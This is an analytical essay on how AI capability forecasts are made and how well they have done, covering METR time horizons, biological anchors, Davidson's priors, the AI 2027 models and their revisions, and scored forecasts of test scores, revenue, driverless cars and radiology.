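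METR's own checks support part of this argument. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, horizons doubled even faster, about every 70 days. The researchers also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to tidier ones. METR later found similar exponential trends in other subjects, although the horizons varied widely.

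However, these measures are less independent than they seem. Kwa and colleagues used the seven RE-Bench tasks, among others, to calculate time horizons. Of the 71 quantitative results Costa collected, 52 (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. He calculated that the collection was about as varied as one drawn from fewer than two sources of equal size. Results from the same tasks can share the same errors, so these 52 provide less confirmation than 52 independent results would.

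Epoch's index is a better check because it combines tests by many organisations. But it still relies mostly on questions that can be marked by a computer or against an answer key. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so scores on many different tests could rise together without equal progress on work that is harder to judge. The agreement is good evidence of rapid progress on tasks with clear answers, but much weaker evidence about a researcher's whole job.

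### Success on real research tasks

AI companies have started to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents became much more successful at research tasks between March and October.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

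Success also depended on the kind of work. In a separate breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

We can make a rough comparison with METR by drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, using the geometric midpoint of each range of times. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon is far below the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, but the increase since March implies a doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's rates.

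The 80% horizon, in contrast, rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve became flatter and success rates rose much more on long tasks than on short ones. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same rate on their tasks. If OpenAI's agents really improved this unevenly, 80% success could come much later than a fixed ratio between the two horizons suggests.

A two-parameter curve fits any two figures exactly, so the fit can't show whether the curve is right. The 80% estimate also depends on tasks much shorter than any in the table. Still, Naam reached a similar value from OpenAI's more detailed data. He estimated an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations based on test scores gave values 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that the 80% horizon at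 OpenAI had grown much more slowly since June than those extrapolations implied.

Some of this gap comes from whose times are measured. An OpenAI researcher who already knows the project may finish in 15 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, and METR compares its times with those of a new employee or freelancer. But METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and a difference of that size would explain only part of the gap and none of the slower growth.

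On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new results and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecaster can't extend a trend from that result until some model starts to succeed, just as one couldn't be extended from the small models' zero scores on arithmetic.

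## How do forecasts of general AI get from today's trends to a distant goal?

A trend in time horizons can be used to estimate when AI will be able to complete tasks of a certain length, but most people want to know when AI will be able to do nearly everything a person can. Forecasting that requires solving two quite different kinds of problem together.

| | Distant technology | Trend in AI ability |
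|---|---|---|
| What people predict | When a machine that nobody has built will first work | How a score or time horizon will change |
| Horizon | Usually decades | Usually months to a few years |
| Speed of feedback | One result after perhaps 20 years | New results every few months |
| Life of the yardstick | The goal can stay the same for decades | Tests often saturate within a year or two |
| Who controls the inputs | Often governments, as with fusion | A few companies, which can also slow down |
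| What theory supplies | The parts and the physical limits | A formula for loss, but little about abilities |

Forecasting a date for general AI requires a trend and a threshold, the level on that trend that would count as general AI. Researchers can measure the trend with every new model, but nobody has observed the threshold. The threshold is also the part that these forecasts spell out least clearly, because it serves as both the test of success and the measure of how much progress remains. A 1,000-fold error in the threshold shifts the date by about ten doublings, or almost four years if each doubling takes 4.5 months.

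### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to set the threshold. Scott Alexander explains her method in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* It has four main steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a general AI. Cotra averaged several "biological anchors", giving more weight to the plausible ones. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution.
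2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce this requirement.
3. Project the price of computing and how much companies will spend on it.
4. Find when the largest affordable training run will meet the requirement.

The resulting dates centred on the 2050s. Alexander puts general AI about twelve orders of magnitude beyond the AI of 2020 in "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The time needed to cover that distance depends heavily on the growth rate.

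| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's approximate rate | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The same, with the actual rate of algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Actual rates for everything | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's model gave later dates than the first row implies, partly because she expected the growth in spending to slow. But the table shows that most of the error came from algorithms. She had relied mainly on one study, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She expected slower progress towards general AI, so she used about 30%. The actual gain was about 200%. Later research found that progress is much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones such as matching this classifier. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on the algorithmic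 part of the model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected that there was no reason to trust the anchors. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as new ideas let people build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900. He thought that either deep learning would succeed early or people would invent something better before the 2050s.

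Alexander replies that by 2026 no such change of approach had happened and that progress had mostly followed computing power, as Cotra assumed. The strange anchors also made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. He accepts that Yudkowsky was probably right to expect earlier dates and that the anchors may have averaged out by luck.

This reply supports the trend better than it supports the threshold, which is the amount of computing a general AI needs. When John Crox put the actual growth rates into a 2023 version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. But that date still depends on an estimate of the threshold, which nobody can check until someone builds a general AI. Cotra's original ranges were also too narrow. They gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as what Alexander considers the current median, partly because she used single values for rates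 she was unsure of.

### A forecast without a theory of AI

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, deliberately ignored how AI works. He imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. This person learns only how much effort researchers have made and that they have not yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

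He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After *N* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*N* + 2). The 64 failures from 1957 to 2020 give a chance of 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the period up to 2036. However, the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a larger number, *m*:

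Chance of success next year = 1/(*N* + *m*)

The chance in the very first year is 1/*m*. When the chances of failure over several years are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, which leaves a simple formula for the next *n* years:

Chance of success within *n* years = *n*/(*N* + *m* + *n* − 1)

Davidson chose *m* by comparing AGI with other goals, mainly ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He thought such a project should have at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years, which means *m* is at most about 1,000. He preferred a value of 300. The last column of the table updates his calculation, assuming that 2026 also ends without AGI.

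| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

With *m* at 300, six more failures lower the chance for a single year only from 1/364 to 1/370. The probability for 2036 falls mainly because fewer years remain.

Davidson also adjusted for the growth of the field. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year, but in AI it was growing by about 11%, so he counted each year as nearly three trials. This raised the probability for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Adjusting for growth in computing instead of researchers gave 15%. The full Open Philanthropy report gives each of these three estimates a weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. The weighted average is 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3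 × 15%, or about 8%.

Davidson's model treats research as a series of independent trials, although each year's work builds on the last. He reported that more realistic models gave similar results, including one in which researchers have to achieve several things in turn. The results depend much more on the starting probability, and he called his choice of that number highly subjective.

A more serious limitation is that Davidson left out evidence of how close AI systems were to AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists among the method's weaknesses that its near-term probabilities were too high, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the same omission makes them too low. The calendar version of the method counts the years since 2020 only as failures, so it gives a lower probability than before, even though AI has improved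 enormously. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people to adjust with such evidence, and without that adjustment it is now a poor guide.

### Ten conditions for transformative AI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) reached a far lower figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their target was an AI that could do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at no more than the cost of employing people. They listed ten conditions and multiplied their probabilities.

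| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running an AI worker costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| They greatly expand the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
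| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Critics objected that success at one step would make the others more likely, since an AI able to do research could help design better chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by having each probability assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, which is the correct way to multiply the probabilities of dependent events.

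However, it does not answer a second objection, that a list of ten conditions describes only one route. The calculation leaves out any route that skips a condition. For example, unusually efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. An AI that learned some skills no faster than people do might still be able to automate AI research, and its successors could then learn the rest.

Multiplying many probabilities also means that moderate caution about each one greatly lowers the result. If each of the first five conditions had a probability of 80%, the overall probability would be 12%, about 30 times the original estimate. Even if all five were certain, the five possible disruptions would limit it to 38%.

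The deadline is still 17 years away, so the estimate could prove right. The early evidence is least favourable to its lowest number, the 16% for cost. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated that AI systems were about 30 times cheaper than people on the typical METR task, and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. Those figures cover software tasks that people can do at a computer, so they are weak evidence about the cost of a general worker or a robot.

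### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* is part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In the scenario, companies automate coding in 2027, and AI then improves itself very quickly. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The writers accepted that including so much detail made the exact story less likely to come true.

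Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast a "superhuman coder" rather than general AI itself. They expected this milestone to speed up the rest of AI research. To reach it, a company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

In Jurkovic and Lifland's simpler model, the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubles every 4.5 months. The forecast also depends on the time horizon at which an AI would be a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median estimate was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years, a span of almost 14 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, the model would reach the two ends of that range more than five years apart.

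The two forecasters also thought doublings were about as likely to speed up as to keep a constant pace. If they speed up, each takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows what their central values imply, before adjusting for the cost and speed of the AI, unreleased models and AI's own contribution to research.

| Time horizon required | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
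|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | December 2028 |

The last row shows why a blogger writing as titotal attacked the model in June 2025. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity by the end of 2028 whatever time horizon it starts from. An AI that could do only one-second tasks in March 2025 would reach a ten-year horizon only five months later than one that started at 15 minutes. Titotal argued that a model so insensitive to current ability was not really extrapolating from data, and that the curve fitted past time horizons badly.

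Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for expecting doublings to speed up. METR's data showed faster growth since 2024, and for people, the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller than the step from one day to two. An AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, because no human task would be too long for it. But it does not follow that AI will reach an infinite horizon in 2028. That date depends largely on the 10% figure, which was a judgment.

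Their second model first extrapolated when AI would reach top human scores on the RE-Bench research tasks, probably in 2026. It then listed seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's central estimates for closing the gaps add up to about 43 months, and those of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch add up to 75. Part of the difference comes from the last gap, "unknown unknowns", for which Lifland allowed 5.5 months and FutureSearch 14.7.

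This model also contained a programming error that made its median date about nine months too early. For example, if AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 now and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, the code used a factor of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. Lifland's own median in April 2025 was already 2030, two to three years later than either model's, because he expected the models to have such faults.

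### Measuring coding speed instead

The AI Futures Project replaced these models in December 2025. Its new milestone was an "automated coder", reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to rely mainly on time horizons, saying it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

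The size of this problem depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on random tasks from inside AI companies. The same model's horizon could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or more than five doublings, between these two kinds of task.

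Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. They assumed that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. This puts the automated coder in May 2028.

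Forecasting with uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work, makes the threshold clearer but the starting point harder to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 would delay the forecast date to spring 2030, while starting from 4 would bring it forward to September 2027. People may also overestimate this speedup in their own work.

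The group also extrapolated company revenue to the level they expected of a firm with an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because the same person chose the uncertain inputs to each method. The group said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they might have been subconsciously biased.

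### The revision of November 2026

Three months later, the group changed its dates again in response to METR's report on Anthropic. METR's estimates imply that AI alone had raised the speed of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

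They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations of several measures put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

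They also filtered their main model's simulations, keeping only those in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in these was February 2027. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right and its inputs were wrong, but if the model itself is wrong, the few matching simulations may be poor guides to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion.

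The evidence from METR is also uncertain, since METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Forecasters who extrapolate to a superhuman researcher assume that this limit on AI's contributions will soon disappear.

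Other forecasters read the report differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thought some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

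### Different targets and different speeds

Forecast dates for general AI are hard to compare because they refer to different achievements. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass four tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a video game. For the "first general AI system", the tests are harder and a robot must also assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

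| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target | Median date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in non-physical occupations | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
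| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The two Metaculus dates come from largely the same community in the same month, so the gap of about four years mostly reflects a disagreement about the target. The three forecasts for an automated coder share the same target, yet their medians differ by more than two years and their ranges by much more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, whereas Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

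Most of the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 and the earlier dates from Lifland and colleagues must come from different expectations about pace. The Institute's target is far more demanding than an automated coder, but the target in the last row is at least as demanding as the Institute's, and Lifland and colleagues give it a substantial chance of being met before 2028.

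The forecasts differ partly because of their timing and conditions. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and its date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the date would be even later. Lifland and colleagues assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if a long pause delayed AI, that would not show that they had misjudged the technology.

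The conjunctive estimate can be adjusted in the same way, by removing the robots, regulation, wars, pandemics and depressions from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list. That leaves five conditions and raises the probability from 0.4% to about 1.6%. Even with an easier target and no outside disruption, they would expect AI to arrive much later than the AI Futures Project does.

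## How well have forecasts of AI progress done so far?

Most of the dates people now give for general AI are still in the future, but older forecasts have had time to succeed or fail. Researchers and writers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Since 2021, several groups have also asked forecasters to predict test scores, company revenue and other outcomes that can be checked within a few years.

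### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years, and 15 had already passed.

Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this, since only 12 of the 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate gave a date within five years of the person's expected death. The second is that AI is always about 20 years away, and the evidence for it was better. Thirty-four of the 95 predictions (36%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, and the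 15 failed predictions had a similar pattern.

If AI was 20 years away in 1990, a good forecaster in 2000 should have said it was ten years away. If forecasts keep putting AI the same number of years away for decades, that suggests forecasters are learning little as time passes. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, treats the similarity of old and new predictions as weak evidence of this.

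The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, came from a mistake. Grace (2016) showed this in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had thought a spreadsheet column recorded whether people were experts, when it recorded how people reached their predictions. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

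| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts clearly differ. People who work on general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because those who think it is far away choose other work. Human-level AI had not arrived when Armstrong made the table, so the table doesn't show which group was most accurate.

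### Forecasts of test scores in 2021 and 2022

Jacob Steinhardt started one of the first scored contests in forecasting AI progress in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score AI would reach on each of four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. Each test had a prize fund of $5,000. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

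| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far outside the range that forecasters considered likely. Steinhardt thought most AI researchers would have done even worse. In 2021, he had been surprised that the forecasters expected a MATH score above 50% by 2025.

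The size of the MATH error depended partly on timing. The developers of a model called Minerva published its score of 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But timing doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022.

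Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and this time he did well. The MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, where the 50th would mean his median was exactly right. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the crowd on Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was far too low again.

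For MATH, Steinhardt extended past trends and also listed specific ways models could improve, with an estimate for each. Most of the improvements on his list happened, although he forgot that developers would train larger models on more text. This is a small example of a forecaster doing better by breaking a problem into parts. But he was forecasting only two scores, just after Minerva had shown how quickly they could rise.

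In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters are generalists with exceptional forecasting records. Many qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

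By 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
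| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, compared with 1 in 500 for the experts. They were not independent, because better language models raised all four results, so it is fairer to count one or two large errors than four.

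The experts did better on AI partly because they were better informed. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed 55%. Steinhardt says this was because they failed to predict Minerva's result, which some experts may already have seen.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, they did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The groups' median forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate than extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

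### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and social media. They were unusually confident about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

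| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
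| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were much better than those of 2021, but the almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath came partly from errors that cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

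Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so participants were fairly well calibrated. For revenue, only 58% did. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, as the companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But revenue also grew almost fivefold, while many participants expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point.

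Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, giving these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The forecasters had to predict the company's decisions as well as its technology. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.

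The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

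AI therefore reached the experts' forecast for 2030 almost five years early. But a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. A difference of three problems is weak evidence of a large error, although the difference is in the same direction as the errors of 2022.

In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to the panel's forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

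The experts' forecast looks low even without that result. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every 216 days, slightly slower than the average METR has measured since 2019. At the faster rate METR has measured since 2023, the horizon would have reached 5.8 hours by then. The experts either expected a slowdown or did not use the recent trend.

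### Cars, radiologists and AI 2027

Some well-known forecasts have been far too optimistic. In 2016 Ford promised a fully driverless car for ride-hailing services by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Neither happened, and Ford stopped funding its driverless-car venture in 2022. The technology did work in some places roughly on time. Waymo began offering the public driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was providing over 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a few American cities, not across the country as companies had promised.

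Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Software can now match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding signs of cancer in mammograms, yet American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton combined a forecast about reading images with one about demand for radiologists, and the first was much more accurate.

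These examples can't show how often such forecasts fail, because people remember them for having failed. Ford and Lyft also had commercial reasons to sound confident. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* offers a fairer test because it made many specific predictions, and the group later checked them all. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the nine months after publication would have covered about six months of the scenario.

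| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The writers graded their own predictions, and the overall figure depends on how they combined the grades. They averaged the grades within each category first, so that seven predictions about computing power would not dominate the result. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives an average of 75%, and the median grade is 84%. The writers later said the overall pace was more like 75%.

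The grade for time horizons depends on which line the writers compare with the data. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the writers, the grade for how much AI speeds up software research was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level.

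*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favourable and put progress about one month behind the scenario. The scenario has AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and METR's more recent assessment of Anthropic implies a factor of about 1.7. That estimate is uncertain and does not measure exactly the same quantity, but it suggests that progress is closer to the scenario than the first grade implied.

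Many forecasts in scenarios of AI progress cannot be graded yet. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted general AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track. It rated one, that freely available models would fall behind, as clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to judge.

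### Do forecasters underestimate scores and overestimate real-world effects?

People who follow AI often say that test scores rise faster than forecasters expect, while practical effects arrive more slowly. The table sorts the outcomes above by the direction of the forecast error. It leaves out OpenAI's risk ratings, which are neither test scores nor practical effects, and the time horizon forecast, whose target date has not yet arrived.

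| | Forecast too low | About right | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test scores** | MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2, QuALITY, Mathematical Olympiad, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified, adversarial CIFAR-10 |
| **Effects outside tests** | AI companies' revenue | | Driverless cars, replacement of radiologists, public concern about technology, OpenAI's valuation |

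There is reasonable evidence that forecasters underestimate progress on tests, since they did so for eight of the twelve tests. The evidence that they overestimate AI's practical effects is weaker. The table includes cars and radiologists because they are famous failures, and OpenAI reached its predicted valuation only four months late. Revenue is probably the best of these measures of how useful customers find AI, and forecasters underestimated it. One participant in the AI Digest survey wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual pattern.

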